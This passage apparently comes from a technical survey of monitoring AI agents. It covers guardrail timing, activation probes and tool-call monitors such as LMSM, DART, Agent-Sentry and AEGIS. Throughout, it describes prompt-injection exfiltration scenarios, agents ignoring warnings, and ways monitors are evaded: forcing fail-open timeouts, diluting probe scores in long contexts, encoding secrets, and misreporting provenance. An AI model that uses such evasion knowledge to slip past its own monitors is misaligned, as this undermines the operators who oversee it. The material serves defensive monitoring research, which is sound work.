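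Yu, Wang and colleagues estimated these delays by replaying finished responses at fixed speeds. They assumed that every check takes 36 milliseconds, so the results leave out competition for the GPU and slow checks under load. If a guard slowed to 200 milliseconds per check, it would add 2.2 seconds to a response that takes 1.1 seconds to write at 7 milliseconds per token.

SentGuard also shows that training can make a monitor flag unsafe responses earlier, as well as more accurately. It compares a version trained only on complete responses with one also trained on partial responses. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, training on partial responses moved the average flag from sentence 8.9 to sentence 2.6. At ten tokens per sentence and 7 milliseconds per token, that saves about 440 milliseconds, longer than the model needs to write the whole upload command. Across five benchmarks, the final guard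 flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe responses within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41 percent of safe responses at some point, which would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

These results come from conversational text. Shell commands don't have sentences, so an operator would probably need to split them into fixed-length chunks, which may make the guard less reliable. Wei and colleagues retrained SentGuard and ran it every ten tokens on one benchmark. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.92 for complete responses but 0.83 when a flag on any partial response counted. The score did not fall on three other benchmarks, where the guard checked at sentence boundaries. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the boundaries may not be the only reason for the different results.

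**Holding the finished call** suits agents better than overlapping. Users benefit from seeing text early, but a tool call can't run until it is complete, so clearing its first 50 tokens early doesn't let it start sooner. One check at the end adds the same 36 milliseconds and can be based on the whole command. The agent's reasoning and messages aren't delayed.

OpenAI's toolkit supports this with checks attached to individual tools, which can allow a call, skip it and send the model an explanation, or halt the run. When a call needs human approval, the software records that instead of executing the call. The application can store the state of the run and resume it later, so the agent's work isn't lost even if approval takes days.

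The check has to be attached to the tool. In the same toolkit, checks on the user's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final output run only for the last one. If an agent in the middle of the chain deletes a file, neither check covers the deletion.

**Alerting afterwards** doesn't slow the agent, but the judge's verdict on the upload arrives 1.1 seconds after the records start to leave. Some software makes this the default. Agno's *Non-blocking hooks accelerate AgentOS workflows* (2025) announced that functions attached before and after an agent's run would become background tasks, which might finish after the request had returned. Developers had to move anything the agent must wait for into the main program. A safety check that a developer overlooked would still have produced verdicts, but it would no longer have stopped anything.

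A verdict that arrives after an action has run can still prevent the next one. The median Codex step takes about 6 seconds, so a judge that needs 1.2 seconds usually finishes before the agent's next call is ready. The software could enforce this by running each call immediately but holding the next one until the previous verdict arrives. With one call per step, at most one harmful action would get through, and the agent would rarely have to wait. This works well against harm that takes many steps, but it doesn't prevent harm done in a single call, such as an upload.

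### LMSM's release gate

All of these arrangements assume that the check actually runs. Zhang and colleagues built LMSM so that a missing check can't pass for a favourable one. For each request, the system keeps an execution record of the observations and evaluations that the operator's policy requires. At the end of the request, it assigns one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | What the user gets |
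|---|---|---|
| Failed | A required observation is missing, or an evaluation that was due did not run | A fixed refusal |
| Not reached | Generation ended before the point of evaluation | Whatever the policy specifies for this case |
| Completed | Every required observation and evaluation took place | The response or the refusal, according to the decision |

LMSM tests for failure first, so a request with a missing observation fails even if it also ended early. The release gate then combines the outcome with the policy's decision and applies both to that request only.

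Before the server starts, another check confirms that the engine can deliver every activation the policy needs. Zhang and colleagues tried 11 unsupported configurations, including a compiled model that lacked the capture code, and LMSM refused to start in all of them. They bypassed this check for the 416 fault tests described earlier. All of those tests ended in refusals, and other requests in the same batches kept their correct state. In a separate test with 5,704 short answers, the system marked a request as "not reached" if and only if the answer had ended before the evaluation.

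These results are strong evidence for the faults they cover, but the record only shows that an observation arrived, not whether its value is correct. If a bug made the capture code write wrong numbers at the right time, the outcome would still be "completed". The tests also removed observations deliberately, in ways the designers had anticipated.

### When the policy evaluates

LMSM can evaluate its rules on two schedules. The checkpoint schedule evaluates them once, after a fixed number of generated tokens. In the tests, it did so after 64 tokens and combined evidence from the prompt, tokens 1 to 32 and tokens 33 to 64. The "anytime" schedule updates its evidence after every token and acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold, which happened at a median of 14 tokens. At 7 milliseconds per token, 14 tokens take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for the checkpoint.

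A checkpoint at token 64 suits agents poorly. The upload command has only 60 tokens, so if the model writes nothing else, the monitor never evaluates it. The outcome is "not reached", and the policy's rule for short answers decides whether the command may run. If the rule is to allow short answers and log them, the records leave the machine. For longer outputs, the checkpoint comes too early. The median Codex step has 184 output tokens, so the last 120 go unexamined, and the tool call comes after the reasoning and the message. An agent monitor should evaluate either at every token or at the end of each tool call.

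### Text that has already gone out

LMSM's main implementation holds the whole response until generation ends, so any refusal comes before the user has received any of it. Zhang and colleagues note that the gate could also release text as the model writes it, holding each token only until the checks that cover it have finished. A later refusal could then stop the rest of the response but couldn't withdraw what the user had already received.

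This limit applies even when a monitor checks every token before release. If the evidence crosses the threshold at token 14, the first 13 tokens have already passed their checks and been released. The first 13 tokens of a long set of instructions are rarely enough to do harm, but a complete password can fit in that space.

When text is checked after release, larger chunks expose the user to more unchecked text. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* says that its guardrail software, by default, checks text in chunks of 200 tokens after sending it to the user. At 7 milliseconds per token, the user receives 1.4 seconds of text before the first check begins. If the text fails the check, the stream ends with an error message, but the text remains on the user's screen. AWS doesn't offer masking of sensitive information in its asynchronous mode because it would have to alter text that the user already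 has.

Tool calls don't have this problem, because the software can discard a call at any time before executing it.

### What to do when a check doesn't finish

A gate also needs a rule for checks that crash or take too long. The vendor API7 offers a gateway that sends traffic to outside guardrails. In one of its configuration examples, the gateway waits up to 2 seconds for a decision and, with fail-open off, blocks the request if the guardrail fails or times out.

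Failing closed is especially disruptive for agents because they make so many calls. If 1 percent of checks time out, about one in ten average coding requests would have at least one blocked call. Blocking a call can also leave a task half done. If an agent has deleted an old database table and the gate blocks the command that loads the new one, the block causes an outage.

Failing open keeps the agent working when a check times out, but it also lets an attacker bypass the monitor by slowing the check, for example by hiding the harmful part in a very long input. Under a 2-second limit, a judge that normally takes 1.2 seconds has only 0.8 seconds to spare for longer inputs.

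An operator can choose differently for each tool, and could fail open for reading public documentation but fail closed for transferring money. For slow but important actions, the software can also save the state of the run, as in OpenAI's approvals, and repeat the check when the monitor is available again. This delays the task, but the agent doesn't have to abandon it.

### Does reversibility make a gate unnecessary?

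With non-blocking monitoring, a verdict can arrive after an action takes effect, but detection and repair together must finish before the effect spreads to something the operator can't restore. The usual argument for this approach, that a late verdict does no harm if the operator can undo the action, holds only if both finish by then.

Suppose an agent inserts a security hole into a program under version control, and the judge flags the edit 1.2 seconds later. If the program first runs at the agent's next step, about 6 seconds after the edit, the operator has almost 5 seconds to restore the previous version. Non-blocking monitoring is sufficient here if three conditions hold. Any work worth keeping must already be committed, because restoring the file would erase a human colleague's uncommitted changes. The agent must not be able to rewrite the stored history. Nothing may use the file before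 it is restored, which rules out systems that reload or deploy a program automatically whenever a file changes.

If an agent emails confidential prices to a competitor, the operator can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but can't make them forget the prices. An alert after sending is therefore not enough. The operator can delay the message without delaying the agent. If outgoing mail waits in an outbox for 30 seconds, the judge has more than enough time to read it before it is sent, and the agent can continue with its next task. The outbox helps less when the agent needs a reply before it can continue. The tool must also report the message as queued, since the agent might otherwise act as though it had arrived.

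Suppose an agent posts an access key on a public page. The operator can cancel the key, but that only prevents future access with it. Someone may already have used it to copy a database in the first ten seconds, or to create new accounts that keep working after the key stops. A fast alert can limit this damage but can't undo it, so a gate needs to check the post before the agent publishes it.

That gate can be simple. An example in OpenAI's documentation rejects any tool call that contains "sk-", the beginning of a typical secret key. A text search like this takes negligible time, so there is little reason to run it in the background. It would miss a key that the agent had encoded or split in two, and catching those would require a slower monitor.

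### Which actions need a gate

A defender of non-blocking monitoring can reply that most of an agent's actions are like the file edit. If only a few calls send messages, move money or expose secrets, the operator can gate those and let everything else run.

Those calls are hard to identify beforehand. OpenAI suggests pausing for approval before cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive calls to outside services. For a coding agent, that covers most of its work, since command execution was the most common tool in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected. A list of tool names is therefore too coarse. Sorting individual commands is more precise, but the same command can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. For example, deleting a folder called "build" does no damage if the agent can recreate its contents, but the folder might hold the only copy of something. The program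 that sorts the commands also becomes a monitor, and any irreversible command it misclassifies runs without a pause.

Actions that each look reversible can also combine to have an irreversible effect. For example, an agent might change a configuration file and then save it to a shared folder, and a scheduled program might publish it overnight.

A better approach is to limit what the agent can reach, so that the operator doesn't have to predict the effect of every command. If the agent works on a copy of the files, with no network access and no production credentials, the operator can undo almost anything by discarding the copy. The gate then only has to cover actions that reach outside the copy, such as opening outgoing connections or merging the agent's work into the original. OpenAI's advice for cybersecurity agents includes separate limits on files, network access and identities, as well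 as a check of each sensitive call. This doesn't solve the problem for agents that have to change live systems, such as those that repair servers or answer customers.

Gating every call may delay those agents less than is assumed in the argument for non-blocking monitoring. Waiting for the 1.2-second judge before every call would lengthen an average coding request by about 5 percent. An operator who can accept that delay doesn't need to decide in advance which calls a machine should check. The small class still matters for human approval, where each pause may last minutes, and for services such as voice assistants, where a user would notice even one extra second.

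## What scores from activations detect and miss

Waiting for a monitor's verdict helps only if the verdict is right. Much of an activation monitor's accuracy depends on the examples used to train its probe and on how it combines thousands of token scores into one score.

### From an activation to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a weight and adds up the results:

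$$s_t = w^\top x_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$ at one layer, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The score $s_t$ can be any number, and $p_t$ is that score converted to a value between 0 and 1. A score of −2 becomes 0.12, and a score of 4 becomes 0.98. In a model of width 4,096, the probe has 4,097 numbers.

To train the probe, a developer collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations. An optimizer then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

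$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_i$ is the probe's output for that text. Confident wrong answers increase the loss most. The model's own weights stay the same. LMSM uses 15 such probes, one for each kind of content that the policy covers.

The labels usually apply to whole texts, but the probe scores individual tokens. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences, and a probe trained to score every token in it as harmful would learn to flag those sentences too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's probes deal with this. The training loss gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. Training also averages scores over a sliding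 window, which keeps one stray token from deciding how the probe classifies the whole exchange.

### One harmful command among 10,000 tokens

Suppose an agent's trajectory has 10,000 tokens. Ordinary tokens score −2, but the agent writes one harmful command of 40 tokens that each score 4. A second trajectory of the same length is harmless, but one of its tokens, perhaps the word "exploit" in a file name, also scores 4. The monitor flags a trajectory if its combined score exceeds 2.

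| Rule | What it computes | With the harmful command | Harmless, with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | Highest token score | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Moving average | Highest value of $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$ | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten-token window | Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens | 4.00 | −1.40 |
| Attention | Average weighted by learned importance | −1.55 | −1.99 |

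The mean misses the command because it averages the command's scores with those of 9,960 ordinary tokens. The maximum catches the command but also flags the harmless trajectory. If one ordinary token in 10,000 gets a stray high score on average, the maximum will flag 63 percent of harmless trajectories of this length.

The moving average and the window both require several high scores close together, so they classify both trajectories correctly. They differ when the harmful part is very short, such as a three-token option that makes a command delete files without asking. The highest average over any ten-token window is then −0.2, so the window misses it, while the moving average passes 2 at the second token.

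An attention probe learns a second list of numbers, $q$, which determines how much each token counts:

$$S = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}}$$

In the example, each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. In a 400-token text, the 40 harmful tokens would have 69 percent of the weight, and the score would be 2.1, high enough to flag the text. The same 40 tokens would have only 7 percent of the weight in a 10,000-token text, and less than 1 percent in the median Codex context of about 116,000 tokens. A developer who tests the probe only on short texts won't notice the problem.

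### Long prompts in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in practice. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and used no very long prompts in training or in setting the thresholds. They then tested the probes on requests embedded in computer code, with prompts of up to about a million tokens.

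The table includes two of the paper's own designs. MultiMax computes several learned scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across all tokens, and adds these values together. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and takes the highest average. The last row shows a language model that reads the prompt as text.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
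|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, MultiMax rule | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

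Averaging the scores misses nearly every long attack. Rules based on the maximum score catch nearly all of them but flag many harmless prompts, partly because a longer text has more chances to cross a threshold chosen on short texts. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns. These attacks resemble an agent's trajectory more closely than a single long prompt does. Some of the test sets are also small. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, in which 11.5 percent would be seven conversations.

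Google has put probes that detect cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this deployment, but the probe they selected may not be the one in use. They studied only prompts and left probes on the model's output, where an agent's tool calls appear, to future work. They also did not test whether a probe can flag a response partway through.

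### Probes in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's system monitors output to stop users from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and the ones it flags go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. It flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with a 0.38 percent refusal rate for the company's earlier system. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate is also close to 0.05 percent.

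The flag rate doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed unflagged. To test for misses, Anthropic paid people to try to break the system. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. These results are for the whole system, so they can't be credited to the probes alone. But on a fixed set of attacks, probes did about as well as small classifier models trained for the task, and combining the two worked better than either alone because they made different mistakes.

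### LMSM's results and the choice of judge

Zhang and colleagues tested LMSM's probes by measuring how many harmful responses reached the user. They ran Qwen3-4B on 602 HarmBench prompts with three random seeds, and Llama Guard 3 judged each released response. Without enforcement, 39.4 percent of the responses were harmful, compared with 3.3 percent under the policy that decides once, after 64 tokens. False refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, rose from 0.8 to 3.1 percent.

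The official HarmBench classifier, used as a second judge, rated 50.1 percent of the unprotected responses and 8.4 percent of the protected ones as harmful. By its ratings, the policy removed 83 percent of the harmful responses, compared with 92 percent by the first judge's ratings. The share that still gets through is more than twice as high according to the second judge, so an operator deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable should not rely on a single judge.

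The false-refusal figures come from only 250 prompts, so the increase is from 2 prompts to about 8. The policy intervened in 2.2 percent of 3,042 ordinary requests. Almost all of these were open-ended writing and chat requests, and none came from the mathematics and programming problem sets.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the probes to a different dataset, WildJailbreak. On 224 HarmBench prompts about behaviours not used in development, harmful responses fell from 36.2 to 2.2 percent, so the probes had not merely memorised the test topics. But the single-turn tests did not include conversation histories, retrieved documents or tool results, which make up most of an agent's context.

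### High stakes and the last token

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise situations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They generated training examples with GPT-4o, read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, and tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical conversations and tool-use requests.

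The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the strict thresholds that a monitor needs. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55 percent. The test was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because it excluded examples whose stakes were ambiguous.

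Of six ways to combine token scores, the best were attention, a score-weighted average and the plain mean. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. This is a problem for monitoring agents, because the last prompt token is the one whose activation is always available under prefix caching. *ProbeX* reports an AUROC of 0.994 for a last-token refusal probe on XSTest, but good results on short, one-sentence prompts don't show that a single activation can represent a conversation or a long agent session.

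### Scores that build up over a trajectory

DART is the only one of these probes tested on full agent trajectories. Its score adds up movements along a harm direction, so harm that arrives in small steps can push the score over the threshold even if no single step would.

Adding up scores also adds up errors. For Qwen3-8B, each harmless piece of context moved the total by about −6 on average in one analysis. After five of them the total is −30, and an injected instruction worth, say, 15 raises it only to −15, which is still below the starting point. A monitor that looks for the highest total would find it at the beginning of the trajectory, before the attack. Wang and colleagues correct this by removing from the harm direction $w$ the part that ordinary use also moves along:

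$$u = w - (w^\top m)\,m$$

where $m$ is the average harmless movement, scaled to length 1. They then remove the main directions in which harmless movements vary, such as the difference between tool results and user messages. The correction happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the monitor.

The tests covered six models on two benchmarks. In ASEval, an attacker's instructions appear in an otherwise normal trajectory, on average in 1.8 of 6.7 pieces of context. The uncorrected direction caught 7 to 40 percent of attacks, and the corrected one caught 60 to 85 percent with no false alarms. In MT-AgentRisk, every user turn advances the harmful task, and DART caught every attack.

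The false-alarm rate was much harder to control. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10 percent of harmless calibration runs. On new harmless runs from MT-AgentRisk, it flagged none for one model and 28 percent for another, with an average of 12 percent. There were no false alarms on ASEval, but if each model had about 40 harmless runs to match its 40 harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

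When DART raises a flag, it also adds a warning to the agent's context. With these warnings, the share of successful attacks fell from 84 to 25 percent on MT-AgentRisk and from 97 to 52 percent on ASEval. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal. These figures don't measure damage, because an agent can do harm and then refuse to continue, or agree to a request and fail to carry it out. On MT-AgentRisk, all the attacks that still succeeded had been flagged. Some models ignored the warning, which they could not have done with a gate on the tool call.

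### Topic, recognition and harm

A high score can reflect the topic of the text, the model's internal representation of something as harmful, or the harm an action will do. These often coincide in benchmarks, where harmful requests are about bombs and harmless ones about cooking, but they diverge in agent work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the folder "reports-2023", and it does. In another session, the user asks only for a summary of the folder, but the agent runs the same deletion command. In a third, the agent edits a backup program to keep copies for 9 days instead of 90. The edit looks like routine maintenance, but that night the program erases 81 days of backups.

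| Action | Topic score | Recognition score | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested deletion | High | Low | None, if the user meant it |
| Unrequested deletion | High | High, if the model represents that nobody asked | The folder is lost |
| Backup edit | Low | Low if it is a mistake, possibly high if it is deliberate | Most of the backups are lost |

A probe that tracks the topic of deletion gives the first two actions the same score, so depending on the threshold, it either interrupts the user's legitimate work or lets the unrequested deletion through. It also misses the backup edit.

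A probe could in principle separate the two deletions even though the commands are identical, because the activations also reflect the user's earlier request. But the probe would need training examples in which permission distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. A probe trained on dangerous and ordinary prompts can't be expected to learn that difference.

Activations can't reveal a fact that is neither in the context nor in what the model learned in training. If the agent has no information that the folder is the only copy, a probe can't detect that it is. If the agent changes the backup period by mistake, its activations may look like those of any other edit. Detecting such harm requires checking the files or the program's effects.

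Existing probes respond at least partly to topic. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless prompts about cybersecurity. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the result. The probe could also fail on prompts that paired a reassuring word with a crime, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering".

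Operators sometimes want to detect the topic itself. LMSM can use rules built from published interpretability features instead of its own probes. With two such rules combined, it refused 94 to 97 percent of requests for book text and song lyrics in a held-out test. The models rarely reproduce such texts word for word anyway, so the rules mainly enforce a ban on the requests themselves.

Matched examples can show which of the three a score tracks, but only if the pairs differ in the right way. In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different internal signal reveals harmful prompts. Some models send each token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts, and the GPU's activity shows how busy each expert is. The researchers replaced the harmful expressions in each prompt and kept the sentence structure. The signal distinguished the original prompts from the altered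 ones, but since the pairs differ mainly in those expressions, it could reflect vocabulary alone.

To test a probe on the deletion, an operator could write 100 pairs of sessions that end in the same command, which the user has permitted in only one session of each pair. If the unrequested deletion scores higher in only about 50 pairs, the probe has learned nothing about permission. The user should mention deletion in both sessions, for example by asking the agent to delete a different folder in the unrequested case. Otherwise, a probe could pass the test just by detecting the word "delete" in the request.

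DART's benchmarks partly meet this standard. MT-AgentRisk pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and ASEval pairs each attacked trajectory with the original. DART therefore can't score well on them just by detecting which tool is in use. It might still be detecting the style of an attacker's instructions, which would not help when an agent deletes a folder on its own initiative.

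### When the output probabilities do better

The case for probes depends on activations containing information that is harder to get elsewhere. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this for hallucinations (false answers) in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions each and compared a linear probe with output confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

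Confidence detected wrong answers better than the probe in five of the seven models, and the probe was slightly ahead in the two smallest. The largest gap in the paper's results table was for Pythia-6.9B, where confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 and the probe 0.66. The abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for this model, which does not match the table. Confidence also requires no training data and no hook.

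The probe's advantage was that it could produce a score from the last prompt token, before the answer began, whereas confidence required at least part of the answer. In the larger models, the probe's signal tended to be strongest at that token. The evidence is thin, since the difference was statistically significant in only two models, and in only one after correction for multiple tests.

The study covers models of at most 7 billion parameters, and its result does not carry over directly to harmful actions. Wrong answers often have low token probabilities because the model spreads probability across several alternatives, but an agent that follows an injected instruction to upload a file may write the command with near certainty. Still, a developer who proposes a probe for agents should compare it with simple alternatives on the same trajectories, including output confidence and a text classifier,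 because a good AUROC alone doesn't justify reading activations.

### How scores go stale

A probe depends on how one version of a model arranges its activations. Operators often quantize the model (store its numbers with fewer bits) or fine-tune it on new examples without updating the probe.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B affect activation probes. Duan trained probes for four tasks at six layers, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update, which gave 2,520 usable comparisons. The study counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

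Quantization caused large drops in 0.8 to 3.3 percent of cases, depending on the method, while fine-tuning caused them in 43 to 54 percent. Fine-tuning a quantized model gave the worst results. Across all updates, 57 percent of the tests of privacy probes showed a large drop, compared with 8 percent for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

A small drop in AUROC can come with a serious loss of detection at a strict threshold, which an operator who watches only AUROC could miss. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

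New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had usually preserved the information and mainly changed the direction that separates the two classes. If that direction turns by 60 degrees, a frozen probe measures only half the separation between the classes, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. In a smaller set of repair tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, fixed all 111 probes that needed repair.

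*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning does more damage than quantization. Training models to refuse harmful requests caused clear losses on XSTest. Duan's XSTest probes were his most stable, even after similar training. The models and training data differ, so an operator can't assume that a type of probe that survived one update will survive the next.

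*ProbeX* adds results for number formats used in production. Standard 8-bit and 4-bit formats left its probes intact, but crude rounding to 4 bits lowered the AUROC of a privacy probe at layer 20 by 0.23. Its developer proposes a check that compares the probe's direction with the direction that now separates the classes:

$$R = \frac{\cos(w,\, d_{\text{new}})}{\cos(w,\, d_{\text{old}})}$$

Here $d$ is the average activation of harmful examples minus the average activation of harmless ones, computed before and after the change. A value near 1 means the probe still points in the right direction, and a value near 0 means it no longer separates the classes. The operator can reuse old labelled examples instead of labelling new traffic. In 53 test cases, the check identified every broken probe without a false alarm. But the developer designed it after seeing those cases, so it still needs a test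 on new ones.

The check can't detect a uniform shift in the scores. If an update raises every score by 1.5, $R$ stays the same because the difference between the two averages does, and AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. But at the old threshold, the monitor would flag many more harmless requests. After every update, the operator should therefore also measure recall and the false-positive rate on stored examples at the threshold in use.

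A probe can lose accuracy when the traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. The move from short to long prompts in the Gemini tests is an extreme case, but a new tool or a new group of customers could have a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues found that further training on 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved their probe. With more examples, it did better than a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Attackers can also evade a known probe by adapting their inputs to it.

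If the share of live requests that the monitor flags doubles, rescoring stored examples helps to identify the cause. If their scores are the same as before, the traffic has changed. If their scores have moved too, the model or the capture code has changed. This check doesn't show how many harmful requests the monitor now misses. To estimate that, reviewers have to label a random sample of live traffic that includes low-scoring requests, because reviewing only flagged requests can reveal false alarms but not misses.

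## What monitors of actions and reasoning text detect and miss

A monitor that reads tool calls and text doesn't need access to the model's layers, so an API customer can run one. It also examines the action itself, whereas a probe's score may reflect only the topic. Published monitors of this kind use four main methods.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page. The page contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier's contract to an outside address. The agent reads the page, opens the contract in the company's files and writes a tool call that emails it to that address.

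### Four ways to judge the email

Fixed rules compare each tool call with known patterns. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that intercepts each call before it runs. The firewall collects all the text in the call's arguments, however deeply nested, and flags the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract. It then checks the text against 22 patterns that detect, for example, database attacks, sensitive file names and data sent to outside addresses. Finally, it applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A policy against sending attachments outside the company would block the email with the contract, whether or not the user had asked for it.

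Provenance tracking records where the values in a call came from. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give each argument of a call the record

$$(a, v, s, d)$$

where $a$ is the argument's name, $v$ its value, $s$ its sources and $d$ how the agent derived it. For the email, the record is (recipient, the outside address, the web page, copied word for word). Agent-Sentry treats web pages as untrusted because outsiders can write them. An attacker can reword the instruction, but the address still comes from the page.

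The agent reports these sources itself, and a hijacked agent may misreport them. Agent-Sentry therefore also searches earlier untrusted results for each value to detect when an agent attributes the page's address to the user.

A predictive monitor estimates whether the agent is heading towards harm. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, they count how often one state follows another and estimate

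$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i \alpha}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the total number of moves from state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow state $i$. The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, keeps a possible but unobserved move from getting a probability of zero.

Suppose that 10 percent of agents that read an outside page go on to open a confidential file, and 30 percent of those email it out. All others finish safely. The probability of staying safe is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97 after the agent reads the page and 0.70 after it opens the file. A monitor that intervenes when this probability falls below 0.9 would act once the agent opens the file, before it has written the email.

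A model judge compares the call with the user's request. Agent-Sentry's judge also receives the source of each value, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of the untrusted text, marked as data. The judge should detect that the user asked for a summary and did not mention an email.

The table shows how simple versions of these monitors would treat the attack and two legitimate requests to send the contract.

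| Monitor | Hidden instruction on the page | User typed the address | User said to take the address from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against outside attachments | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Provenance, trusted addresses only | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| Prediction from the states above | Intervenes | Intervenes | Intervenes |
| Judge, if it reasons correctly | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

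Only the judge can distinguish the attack from the request in the last column, because only it reads what the user wanted. But it also reads text from the attacker, which could mislead it, so Agent-Sentry calls its judge last. A classifier first estimates how likely a call is to be malicious from 17 features of the call's provenance. Agent-Sentry runs calls that score below 0.33 and blocks those that score 0.66 or above. It checks the rest against a list of values seen in earlier harmless runs and, if that check is inconclusive, sends them to the judge.

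### Test results

The published tests differ too much for a ranking, because they count different things as harmful and as interruptions.

| Monitor | Test | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents | 96.8% blocked | 3.6% blocked | 0.073 s per run |
| Safety Sentry | 1,436 recorded steps | 92.7% refused | 5.1% led to a needless question | 1.57 s per step |
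| Aegis | 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls | 100% blocked | 1.2% flagged | 8.3 ms per call |
| ProbGuard, strictest setting | Household simulation | Unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 2.6% | Completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 10.4% | Under 50 ms per decision |

Agent-Sentry's judge decided only unclear calls, which made up 3.1 percent of the total. It took an average of 1.2 seconds per call. An average run had two calls that could affect the outside world, so judging all of them would have added 2.4 seconds per run. Judging only the unclear ones added an average of 0.073 seconds, though the few runs that need the judge are still delayed by about 1.2 seconds. The average delay also varies by agent. The shopping agent sent 15 percent of its calls to the judge because it often acts on product pages that outsiders wrote, and it had the highest rate of missed attacks, 9.7 percent.

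The faster layers save time, but they don't clearly make the system more accurate. With a tuned prompt, the judge alone blocked 2.0 percent of harmless runs and missed 4.6 percent of attacks, while the full system blocked 3.6 percent and missed 3.2 percent. With an untuned prompt, the judge blocked 18 percent of harmless runs and missed about a quarter of the attacks. This sensitivity to the prompt is a good reason not to rely on a judge alone.

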